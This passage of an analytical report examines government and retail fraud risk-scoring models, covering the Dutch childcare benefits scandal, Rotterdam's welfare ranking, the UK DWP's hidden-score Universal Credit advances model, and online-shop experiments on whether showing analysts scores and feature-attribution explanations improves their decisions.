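The model was only one cause of the scandal, and Amnesty International does not blame it for all the harm. The government had been taking a harder line on benefit fraud since 2011. The tax authority could reclaim all the benefit a family had received, and stop future payments, because of a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own contribution. A parent who had received €12,000 and fallen €200 short on her own contribution could owe the full €12,000. Poorer families often owed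 more because they had received more.

The tax authority was also under pressure to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. It should have weighed the harm of taking money from honest families against the benefit of catching fraud, but money taken from those families counted toward the target.

Another rule, which used no statistical model, added a second accusation. If the tax authority had labelled parents as fraudsters and they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000, it automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking whether this was true. Parents with this second label had to repay the whole sum at once instead of in instalments. The amount of a debt is no evidence of intent, and the €3,000 limit's only purpose was to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment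 plans. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage.

The size of the scandal also suggests that most of the affected families did not come from the model's monthly list, unless that list was usually much longer than 100 applications. At 100 a month, it would have contained 7,200 applications over six years, some of which must have been in order, while 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021. The comparison is rough, because more than 100 applications may have scored above 0.8 in some months, and not everyone who came forward was necessarily treated the same way.

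### Investigations of whole nationalities

The tax authority also looked for organised fraud, especially by childcare providers. These investigations began with a tip, for instance from the police or a health service. Staff then drew up a list of the parents involved and requested further data on them, including their nationality. They regarded shared nationality, family ties and living in the same area as possible signs of organised abuse.

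In two cases from 2014, staff requested data on every applicant of one nationality. The first began with incorrect deductions for donations in 120 to 150 tax returns, which investigators traced to a single internet address at a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. They suspected somebody was exploiting Ghanaians. The benefits office responded by retrieving data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants for childcare benefit. In its own analysis, the office found no clear link between nationality and abuse and considered a local connection more likely.

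Amnesty International describes this as an investigation of all 6,047 people. The tax authority said it took no further action against Ghanaian applicants as a group, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not confirm this. In the second case, two identity numbers from an earlier fraud investigation became active again, and staff retrieved data on 363 Bulgarian applicants. They classed 246 as risky and decided to summon them to the office by letter.

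The risk model did not select these cases, but investigators sometimes looked up the risk scores of the parents named in a tip to see whether many were high. The model gave foreign parents extra points, so a group of them could look more suspicious partly because they were foreign. Investigators might then have treated the scores and the shared nationality as two separate pieces of evidence.

### The government's account of nationality

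The tax authority told the data protection authority in July 2017 that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office acknowledged that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete. The office still held second nationalities that it had copied from an old population register, although the model did not use them.

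The tax authority defended the model by pointing out that foreign citizenship alone could not produce a high score. This is true of the scorecard, but it does not answer the charge of discrimination, because a foreign applicant was still more likely to face a check than a Dutch applicant who was identical in every other respect. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that both the model and the group investigations discriminated by nationality without an objective justification, but it did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty International called the use of the model racial profiling, arguing that nationality is often part of how people define an ethnic group.

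The state secretary for finance endorsed the data protection authority's conclusions in July 2020, according to a later letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021)). In August 2021, however, the government told Amnesty that considering whether someone was a Dutch citizen did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this distinction. The model still separated Dutch citizens from everyone else, even though it did not distinguish between other nationalities, such as Ghanaian and German.

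The benefits office removed the citizenship indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. It attributed this to better public information and an improved application form, which had reduced the number of incorrect applications. If citizenship had still been a useful predictor, the office would have had no reason under this test to drop it.

### Rotterdam's ranking of welfare recipients

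The city of Rotterdam used a model to rank people on welfare by their risk score and help choose whom to investigate. Its inputs included caseworkers' subjective notes, so a poor impression that a caseworker once wrote down could raise someone's score years later. An investigator who did not know this might take the score as independent support for the caseworker's opinion, when the score was partly based on that opinion.

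Given a reason such as "caseworker's assessment", the investigator would at least have known to read the original note and ask whether it was fair. The Dutch childcare model raised a different problem because it used citizenship, which a caseworker can verify, whereas an impression of somebody's attitude may be impossible to check.

### Compensation and the call for a ban

In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented. The state secretary then promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had received that sum, or more if their losses were higher. Complicated procedures and changing political demands slowed the payments, and some parents faced years of waiting. Amnesty International objected that the scheme did not compensate anyone for discrimination by the model.

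In 2021 Amnesty International wanted governments to stop using nationality and ethnicity in risk scores and to avoid models whose workings staff could not see. *Automating Suspicion*, which it published in June 2026, calls for a complete ban on risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration. The ban would cover systems based on fixed rules as well as those that learn from data, even if a person makes the final decision. The report draws on 133 academic publications and earlier case studies.

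Amnesty argues that human review comes too late, because by the time a caseworker opens the file, the system has already treated the person differently and, in the Dutch case, may also have delayed a payment. It also says that reviewers remain prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it. Better explanations might reduce that bias, but the person would still have been selected for review.

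Amnesty also doubts that a model can learn to recognise benefit fraud at all. Agencies rarely have reliable records of who intended to deceive them, so they train models on substitutes such as mistakes in claims. If they check some groups more often, they will find more mistakes in those groups, and the next model will learn from the results. Removing nationality does not solve the problem, because other inputs can reveal much of the same information. This applies to the Dutch model after October 2018, which still used dozens of other indicators.

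According to Amnesty International's summary, advocates of risk profiling argue that it makes decisions more consistent and directs scarce staff to the cases that need them. Suppose, for example, that 5% of applications contain an error. Caseworkers who check at random would need 600 checks to find 30 errors, and would bother 570 families whose applications were correct. If 30% of the applications a model selects contain errors, caseworkers would need only 100 checks to find 30 errors, and would bother 70 such families.

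Amnesty considers this kind of comparison with random selection shallow, and says that governments have published very little evidence that their systems work. A higher hit rate for errors does not show that an agency has found or prevented fraud. The comparison also leaves out who the 70 families are. If most of them belong to the same minority every month, the model has reduced the total number of needless checks by concentrating them on people who may already face more suspicion.

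Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had taken a narrower position in 2020. It agreed that a higher chance of a check is a disadvantage in itself, but it did not object to ranking applications by risk. It proposed a more precise indicator, combining nationality with registration or a residence permit, that would have spared eligible foreigners the extra points. This would have corrected the defect it had identified, but not the biased records and indirect substitutes that led Amnesty to demand a ban.

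Governments have withdrawn individual systems without accepting a general ban. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports that Sweden suspended a benefits model in November 2025 after investigations found that it disproportionately and wrongly flagged marginalised groups.

A ban would end the unequal selection, but it would not by itself protect people from what happens after a check. Michigan's agency often started from a mismatch in one person's records, and still accused thousands of people without being able to show that they were dishonest. A Dutch family that staff had picked at random could also have lost a year's benefit over a missing signature.

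## The British benefit model whose score reviewers never see

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, and hides the scores from the staff who decide. Dutch caseworkers knew that an application was high-risk but not why, whereas British caseworkers do not know whether an application is high-risk or whether a model played any part in the referral.

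New claimants can wait up to six weeks for their first payment. An advance is a loan of up to the amount of that payment to cover bills in the meantime, and DWP recovers it from later payments. In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

### What reaches the caseworker

The model is a classifier that DWP trained on the outcomes of earlier requests. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record from December 2025, describes the model's output as the probability that a request is fraudulent. If a request scores above a threshold, it goes to a caseworker and payment stops until the caseworker responds, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The caseworker reads the available information, may ask for more evidence, and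 approves or refuses the advance. Someone who is refused can make another request, and DWP decides separately whether they qualify for Universal Credit.

The referral contains no score and does not mention the model. Some referrals are control cases, which DWP draws at random from the requests that the model classed as low-risk. Currie and Spring's *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025) examined DWP's answers to freedom of information requests and found that caseworkers do not know which referrals are control cases. Other fraud controls also stop requests so that they can be checked.

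A caseworker can still tell that a request was referred for review. Suppose 15% of high-risk requests and 5% of low-risk ones are fraudulent. In a queue of 900 high-risk requests and 100 low-risk control cases, 14% are fraudulent, compared with 15% in a queue without controls. With equal numbers of each, 10% are fraudulent. A few control cases can therefore keep caseworkers unsure whether any one request is high-risk, but they hardly change how suspicious caseworkers should be of the average referral. DWP does not publish how many control cases its caseworkers receive.

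### Why DWP hides the score

DWP wants to prevent confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who see a machine's output are also prone to automation bias and to anchoring, in which the first number they see pulls their estimate towards it. A caseworker looking at a blurred payslip may suspect forgery after reading a score of "0.9", but blame a bad camera after reading "0.1".

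In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested whether the timing of advice matters. In two experiments, participants judged defendants in criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Some saw its advice before giving their own judgement and others saw it afterwards. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when it came first. The cases were simulated, so the effect could be larger or smaller for caseworkers who judge real requests every day.

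Professionals' decisions can also depend on whether they see a system's output before or after forming their own judgment. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, in *Who Goes First?* (2022), had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Radiologists who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the system's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

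DWP goes further than either experiment, because its caseworkers never see the score. This also helps it test the model more independently. If caseworkers saw the scores and followed them, they would refuse most high-scoring requests, and the model would look accurate even if its scores were random.

### What the caseworker loses

A caseworker who cannot see a calibrated score loses the information in it. Suppose two requests have scores of 0.05 and 0.5, and the caseworker finds a discrepancy in each that the model did not use. If such discrepancies are three times as common in fraudulent requests as in honest ones, the odds of fraud triple, and the probability rises to about 14% for the first request and 75% for the second. Without the scores, the caseworker has to start from the average fraud rate for the queue in both cases. If that is 10%, both requests end at 25%, which is too high for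 the first and too low for the second.

If the model had already used the discrepancy, a caseworker who saw the score might have counted it twice, as Dutch caseworkers could with nationality. DWP avoids this by withholding the score, but its caseworkers, like the Dutch ones, then have to search the whole file.

Claimants also lose information, because a caseworker who does not know that the model selected a request cannot tell them. Claimants can appeal against a refusal in the usual way, but DWP has no separate process for challenging the selection.

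DWP could keep most of the advantage of blind review and still use the score afterwards. A caseworker would first record a decision without seeing the score. If the two conflicted sharply, for example if the caseworker approved a request that scored 0.95, software would send the case to a second caseworker who also could not see the score. This would take more time, and some honest claimants would wait longer for their money.

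### The results for 2024–25

DWP published its first detailed results in July 2025. It had kept an earlier analysis private because it feared that disclosure would weaken the model. The fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred people in different groups, and how often caseworkers then refused them. A figure of 2 in the table means twice the comparison group's rate.

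| Group | Comparison group | Referral rate | Refusal rate once referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
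| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49.24 is for people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the data because they can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or by moving from an older benefit. DWP advises caution about this result. The pattern for people aged 55 to 65 is more reliable. The model referred them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and caseworkers were much less likely to refuse them.

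The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. Caseworkers refused about the same share of referred people in both groups, so by that measure the model's referrals were about equally accurate for UK and non-UK nationals. If the model refers 200 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals and caseworkers refuse 15% of those, they refuse 30 people and clear 170. For 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, the ratios in the table give 454 referrals, of which caseworkers refuse 66 and clear 388. So for the same number of requests, the model puts more than twice as many apparently honest non-UK nationals as UK nationals through a check.

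DWP checks whether a group's referral and refusal ratios move in the same direction. It was satisfied with the results for couples because the model referred them less often than single people and caseworkers also refused them less often. But referred couples were only about a quarter as likely as referred single people to have their request refused. By that measure, the model's referrals were wrong more often for couples than for people aged 55 to 65, whose results DWP said needed attention. The same weakness in the test affects the result for people who reported an illness.

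DWP concluded that there were minimal concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment, but promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. It also pointed out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a higher rate of fraud among requests listing a particular age or nationality does not mean that people who really belong to that group commit more fraud.

Software paid most unflagged requests on the day people made them, while people whom the model flagged and a caseworker approved waited a median of one day. Up to half of those people could have waited longer, and the figure leaves out honest people whom caseworkers refused. The National Audit Office adds that people under review have to find and supply extra evidence, a burden that falls more heavily on the groups the model refers too often.

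### How could the model be 2.9 times as effective?

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at finding fraudulent requests. However, the sample it describes contains equal proportions of high-risk and low-risk requests, drawn at random from each category, so it is not an ordinary random sample of all requests.

Let *h* be the share of high-risk requests that caseworkers refuse, and *l* the share of low-risk ones. In a sample that is half of each, they refuse (*h* + *l*)/2. The model's advantage over this sample is therefore

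2*h* / (*h* + *l*),

which can never exceed 2, apart from small chance differences between the sample and the full set of referrals. It reaches 2 only if caseworkers refuse no low-risk requests at all. With refusal rates of 15% and 5%, it is just 1.5.

DWP must have calculated the figure in some other way. It most likely weighted the two halves to match their shares of all requests. If the model flags 2% of requests, the weighted refusal rate in the example is 0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.2%, and dividing 15% by 5.2% gives about 2.9. DWP might instead have compared the high-risk requests with only the low-risk half, which would give 3. It calls the sample "stratified", meaning it was drawn separately from different categories, but doesn't give the weights.

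Under both explanations, caseworkers refuse low-risk requests about a third as often as high-risk ones, which is surprisingly often for requests that software would otherwise have paid the same day.

The age results help show how much fraud the model could be finding. The model cannot have referred more than 100% of people aged 66 and over, so it referred at most 1/49.24, or about 2%, of those aged 35 to 44. The limit for people aged 55 to 65 is 2.80 times that, or 5.7%. Since 35-to-44-year-olds were the largest group, the model cannot have referred more than about 4% of all requests. If it finds refusable requests 2.9 times as efficiently as random selection and refers at most 4% of requests, it finds at most about 12% of those that caseworkers would refuse if they read every request. Other fraud controls may catch some of the rest.

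### Learning from requests that nobody suspected

DWP needs control cases because its data, like an online shop's, have selective labels. A caseworker's decision labels each referred request, but a request paid automatically may never be checked carefully. If DWP reviewed only the requests its model flagged, it could count the false positives but not the frauds the model missed.

Retraining would make the problem worse. Suppose fraudsters discover a type of request that the model scores at 0.01. Software pays these requests without a caseworker examining them, so they enter the next training set as legitimate or not at all. Nothing in that training set would lead the new model to score them higher. Random reviews can break this cycle because even a request with a very low score has some chance of reaching a caseworker.

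If caseworkers review 1,000 random low-risk requests and refuse 50, DWP can estimate the refusal rate for all low-risk requests at 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The sample is less useful for finding rare schemes, because one that appears in 1 out of 10,000 requests would probably not turn up among those 1,000. The reviews also delay about 950 people whose requests the model rates low-risk and caseworkers approve, and a larger sample would delay more.

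Peter Schofield, then DWP's most senior civil servant, told MPs that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent (Schofield 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). But if DWP knows what share of requests the model flags, it could already combine the two halves of its sample into a rough estimate of how many requests caseworkers would refuse. Whether that also estimates fraud depends on how often the caseworkers are right.

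### When a refusal counts as proof

DWP counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refuses payment. It has no separate test of whether the claim was fraudulent. According to the National Audit Office, the review outcomes are then used to train the model. Any mistake a caseworker makes therefore becomes part of both the measure of success and the training data.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 high-risk requests are fraudulent, and caseworkers refuse 80% of the fraudulent requests and 10% of the honest ones. They would refuse 160 fraudulent requests and 80 honest ones. DWP would record all 240 as correct referrals, but a third of them would be wrong.

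If only 20 of 1,000 low-risk requests are fraudulent, caseworkers with the same error rates refuse 16 fraudsters and 98 honest people. Fraud is ten times as common among the high-risk requests, but refusals are only about twice as common (240 against 114). Such errors make the model look worse than it is. They might also explain why caseworkers seem to refuse so many low-risk requests.

Other errors make the model look better. If caseworkers wrongly distrust unfamiliar foreign documents, and the model tends to flag people who have them, the wrongful refusals count as successes. The next model will then learn to flag similar people. Hiding the score prevents caseworkers from following it, but doesn't keep their mistakes out of the model's training data. The near-equal refusal rates for UK and non-UK nationals also depend on caseworkers' decisions, so they could conceal a higher rate of wrongful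 refusals in one group.

Adding control cases does not solve this, because the same caseworkers decide them. DWP could have a second caseworker decide a random sample of requests again without seeing the first decision. It could also check how many people lost an advance but later proved their identity and qualified for Universal Credit. Some of these people may have made dishonest requests that caseworkers correctly refused, but a large number would be a warning that caseworkers were refusing honest people. Asked in a parliamentary question whether DWP collects data on false positives, Western (2025), in *Social Security Benefits*, pointed to the fairness assessment. The assessment's closest equivalent to a false positive is a referral that a caseworker approved, which leaves out honest people whose requests caseworkers refused.

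### Savings of less than £5 million

Schofield told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years through around 7,000 refusals, or at most about £710 per refusal. The National Audit Office gives an estimate of £4.4 million for the three years to March 2025. DWP could not say what the model cost because it does not separate that from its other spending on data analysis.

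If caseworkers refuse 15% of the requests the model refers, each referral saves about £106 on average. Reviews that cost less than that would save money, but the savings would also have to cover building and running the model. The saving is smaller if some refused claimants were honest, because they would have repaid the loan.

DWP says the model helped to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported around 100,000 fraudulent claims over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. For 2021–22 DWP estimated £20 million to £85 million, using a wider definition of fraud, and for 2024–25 it estimated £0 to £60 million. The model went into live use in May 2022, so it cannot have caused the fall before then. Its direct savings of under £1.7 million a year are small compared with these sums. It may have deterred some fraudsters, but DWP has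 published no separate measure of that, and Schofield credited the larger reduction to the department's controls as a whole.

Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who argues that such small savings raise doubts about whether the tool is proportionate. DWP replied that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that people always make the final decision. The first claim compares the model with random checks, which might cost more than they save, so it doesn't show that the model is worth its cost.

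Trendall also reported that DWP would publish an assessment of the model's effectiveness in 2026, with details of the retraining. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, concerns that assessment. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee published the letter on 3 September. To determine whether the model is worthwhile, DWP would have to compare its costs with the savings and estimate how many refusals were mistaken.

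### Objections to the secrecy and the selection

Foxglove, a legal campaign group, spent three years investigating a DWP fraud algorithm with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, and planned to challenge it in court. According to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, caseworkers cannot see the score and receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases, the same safeguards as for advances. Foxglove dropped its challenge after concluding that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of a review. For the advances model, that is true only once a review has begun. The model helps determine whose requests software pays automatically, and those people run no risk of a caseworker mistakenly refusing them.

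*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias and criticises DWP for withholding information people would need to challenge the system. Currie and Spring found that DWP had fully answered only seven of 51 information requests about its fraud detection tools. Some people obtained documents only after complaining to the information regulator, while others who asked for the same documents received nothing. DWP maintains that fraudsters could use the details to avoid detection.

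Missing data, as well as secrecy, makes it hard to test the model for discrimination. Too few of the people it referred had answered DWP's optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity to meet the department's own 70% minimum, so DWP measured only age among the characteristics that British equality law protects. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination. DWP is right that answers from a self-selected minority could mislead, but that isn't evidence that the model treats ethnic groups equally.

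The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain after Brexit, looked into the claims of bias by nationality. DWP showed it confidential information, and the IMA took no further action. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA was assured that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. If that is right, the British model avoids the explicit use of citizenship found in the Dutch one, but this does not explain why it refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Other inputs may differ between the groups, and DWP has not published a separate figure for EU citizens.

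DWP is testing another machine learning model, which would help choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. According to *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026), researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab object that only 21% of these reviews find a payment error, so most people go through an intrusive check for nothing. DWP says staff will still make every decision and that it must keep some selection criteria secret.

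Comparing the existing programme with random checks can mislead, because the two count different errors. In 2024–25 the programme's reviews found errors in 20% of claims, according to the National Audit Office, while a random sample for DWP's annual statistics found them in 24%. The random sample counted any error of 10p or more, while the reviews were looking for larger ones, so the lower rate doesn't show that targeting did worse than chance. To find out whether the new model helps, DWP will need to have the same staff check both the claims the model chose and a random selection, by the same standard and without knowing which are which.

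## An online shop's analysts, with and without the score and its explanation

The Dutch benefits office withheld the reasons for a score, and DWP withholds the score itself. Two linked experiments at a large online shop come closest to testing how much a reviewer gains from seeing the score or the reasons for it. In both, the same three professional fraud analysts judged real past orders, first without the model's score, then with it, and finally with the score and an explanation.

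*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiment. Most of the research team worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a second experiment under more realistic conditions, releasing it in 2022 and publishing it in 2024. In that experiment, the score made the analysts faster and some explanations slowed them down again, but neither had a measurable effect on the money the shop lost.

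### The orders that people reviewed

The shop's model gave each order a score from 0 to 1,000. Software approved orders scoring under 500, which made up 82.1% of the total, and refused those above 617, another 3.2%. Analysts reviewed the ones in between, plus some orders outside that range that the shop's own rules had flagged. These figures come from 231,362 orders placed between late September and late November 2019.

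About 15% of the orders in the review band were fraudulent, so a score of 550 did not mean a 55% chance of fraud.

For each order, the analyst's screen showed:

- the billing and delivery addresses
- the goods in the order
- the type of browser and device, and the location of the internet connection
- the history of the card or customer account
- in some conditions, the model's score
- in some conditions, an explanation of the score, placed under the order's details

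The explanation was a feature attribution, which lists how much each input raised or lowered the score. Analysts saw the six inputs with the largest effects, with those that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green. Jesus and colleagues replaced the model's internal variable names with plain descriptions and converted awkward units, for example from seconds to days.

### How an attribution divides up a score

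Suppose the average score of all orders is 100. Orders from a device new to the shop average 250, orders with different billing and delivery addresses average 150, and orders with both features average 550. If an order with both features scores 550, the attribution has to divide the 450 points above the overall average between the device and the addresses.

How many points the device and the address each add depends on which comes first. If the device comes first, it adds 150 points and the address then adds 300. If the address comes first, it adds only 50 points and the device then adds 400. SHAP, a widely used method, averages over the possible orders, which gives the device 275 points and the address 175.

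The experiments also tested two other methods, TreeInterpreter and LIME. TreeInterpreter works on models built from decision trees, which sort orders through a series of checks, and it assigns points in the sequence of those checks. In a tree that checks the device first, the device gets 150 points and the address 300, so the address now looks more important. LIME creates thousands of altered copies of an order, scores them with the model, and fits a simple formula to the results.

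An analyst could see quite different reasons for the same score, depending on which explanation method the shop used. Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared on average 53% of the six inputs each listed, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used just 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one of them appeared in almost 90% of its explanations.

An attribution also depends on the comparison group. If the shop compared the order above only with others from new devices, which average 250, the device would get no points and the address would get all 300. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found this kind of dependence in software that looks for employees who misuse their access. The rankings of inputs changed with the choice of reference users, so the paper recommends recording the comparison group with each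 explanation. It did not test whether recording the group would help analysts.

Even a stable attribution describes only how the model calculated the score. A customer who buys a gift on a new phone and a thief who uses a stolen card can produce the same two red lines in the explanation. To tell them apart, the analyst needs evidence about the customer, such as earlier deliveries to the same address.

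### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 orders from the review band so that half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 with the order data alone, 200 with the score added, and 300 with each type of explanation. They could only approve or refuse each order.

| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
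| Order data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 s |

Analysts who saw the score were right about half the time, as a coin toss would be on this sample. But the evidence that the score made them worse is weak. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would still appear by chance about 8% of the time. Many researchers require less than 5%, though Jesus and colleagues had set their limit at 10%.

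Accuracy was higher with an explanation than with the score alone, but not by enough to rule out chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this improvement as statistically significant, which is not what the first study reported.

Analysts also judged a small set of shared orders and agreed on 77% of decisions with the data alone, 63% with the score and 85% with LIME. Yet LIME was the method they liked least, possibly because its explanations varied so little between orders. Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy, since three analysts who see the same repetitive explanation may all make the same mistake.

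### The second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate doubtful orders. Each of the seven conditions used 500 orders that the analysts had not seen before. The researchers measured the money at stake instead of relying on accuracy, and interviewed the analysts afterwards.

Two of the new conditions used fake explanations, to test whether any list of reasons would have the same effect as a real one. One listed inputs picked at random. The other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase, the customer's house number, or whether the price contained a 4. The researchers chose at random whether each detail appeared to raise or lower the risk.

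Amarasinghe and colleagues measured losses by estimating what each decision was worth to the shop. They assumed that an honest customer would eventually bring in further business worth three times the current order. A refusal had a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business. Refusing a legitimate $100 order therefore cost $50 + $30 = $80. Approving a fraudulent one cost $300, three times its value.

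The study's main measure, labelled "money lost" in the table, is the total cost of wrong decisions divided by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. A legitimate $100 order, for example, adds $400 to that revenue.

| What analysts saw | Money lost | Average time | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders refused | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
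| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

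The score cut the average time by 28 seconds and the escalation rate by more than half. Accuracy rose too, but the small fall in money lost could easily have been due to chance.

Most of the time saved was a senior analyst's, because the three analysts escalated fewer orders with the score. The averages include ten minutes for every escalated order, an estimate based on conversations with the analysts. This allowance accounts for about 35 of the 79 seconds with the data alone and about 13 of the 51 with the score. The three analysts themselves therefore took about 44 seconds without the score and 38 with it. The shop still gained, because a senior analyst's time costs money, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the ten-minute estimate.

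None of the real explanations significantly changed accuracy, escalations or money lost. SHAP added about 16 seconds to the average time and TreeInterpreter about 14. LIME's extra 6 seconds could have been due to chance.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the data alone and 24% of the time with the score. Real explanations raised the 24% by more than 10 percentage points. The analysts were most often sure with LIME, which had the highest losses in the table, although chance could explain the difference in losses.

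The analysts also recognised that the fake explanations were poor. They rated the information on those screens lower than on screens with no explanation, even though the order data and the score were still there. But their losses were about the same as with real explanations, and they escalated fewer orders. Analysts who distrust the information on the screen might be expected to ask for help more often, so neither confidence nor doubt was a good predictor of what these analysts would do.

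### Higher accuracy without lower losses

The score improved accuracy mainly because analysts refused fewer honest customers. The share of frauds they caught barely changed. In 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, analysts with the score would wrongly refuse about 10 customers instead of 16, which saves the shop roughly $460. They would still approve between seven and eight frauds, at a cost of about $2,300.

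Perfect decisions on those orders would be worth $34,000, so the saving is 1.3% of the possible revenue. The measured improvement was only 0.6 percentage points, because real orders differ in value and a few expensive mistakes can outweigh many cheap ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated their calculation with a range of other cost assumptions and never found a significant difference in losses between conditions.

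If the shop had approved every order in the sample without any reviewers, it would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But it would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, if fraudulent and legitimate orders were worth the same on average. Refusing every order would have lost 20%. The analysts lost between 9% and 12%, so their work had value, though they missed at least half of the frauds.

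Under the cost rule, with a loss of $80 for refusing a legitimate order and $300 for accepting a fraudulent one, refusing an order is cheaper once the probability of fraud exceeds 80/380, or 21%. The average order in the review band had a lower probability than that, so an analyst needed some specific evidence of fraud to justify a refusal. Of the orders that analysts refused when they could see the score, 42% were fraudulent.

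### Why the two experiments disagree

The score seemed to reduce accuracy in the first experiment, but it increased accuracy in the second. The artificial fraud rate is an obvious possible explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected little fraud would do badly on a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent. In the first experiment, analysts approved about 77% of the shared orders they saw with the score.

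The effect of the fraud rate can be estimated by keeping the analysts' error rates from the first experiment and applying them to a sample with 15% fraud:

| What analysts saw | First experiment, adjusted to 15% fraud | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 77% correct | 77% correct |
| Data and score | 72% correct | 82% correct |
| Data, score and a real explanation | 78–80% correct | 81–83% correct |

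The adjustment assumes that analysts would have made the same errors at a different fraud rate, which may not be true. But it removes much of the disagreement. The explanations no longer look worse than the data alone, because analysts wrongly refused fewer orders when they had explanations, and wrongful refusals matter more when most orders are legitimate.

The result for the score alone still differs by 10 percentage points between the two experiments. The first experiment's figure comes from only 200 orders, so it may partly be bad luck. The option to escalate also changed the task. Analysts in the first experiment had to guess when they were unsure, while those in the second could escalate the order, which always counted as a correct decision.

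The second experiment deserves more weight because its conditions were closer to the analysts' real job and its samples were larger. Both experiments found that the score saved time, but neither gives good evidence that these explanations helped the analysts make better decisions.

### How much three analysts can show

Only three people took part because the shop had no other analysts for this work. Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for differences between the analysts and found the same effects on speed, but three people cannot represent the profession. Someone new to the job might benefit more from a list of reasons, or might trust it too much.

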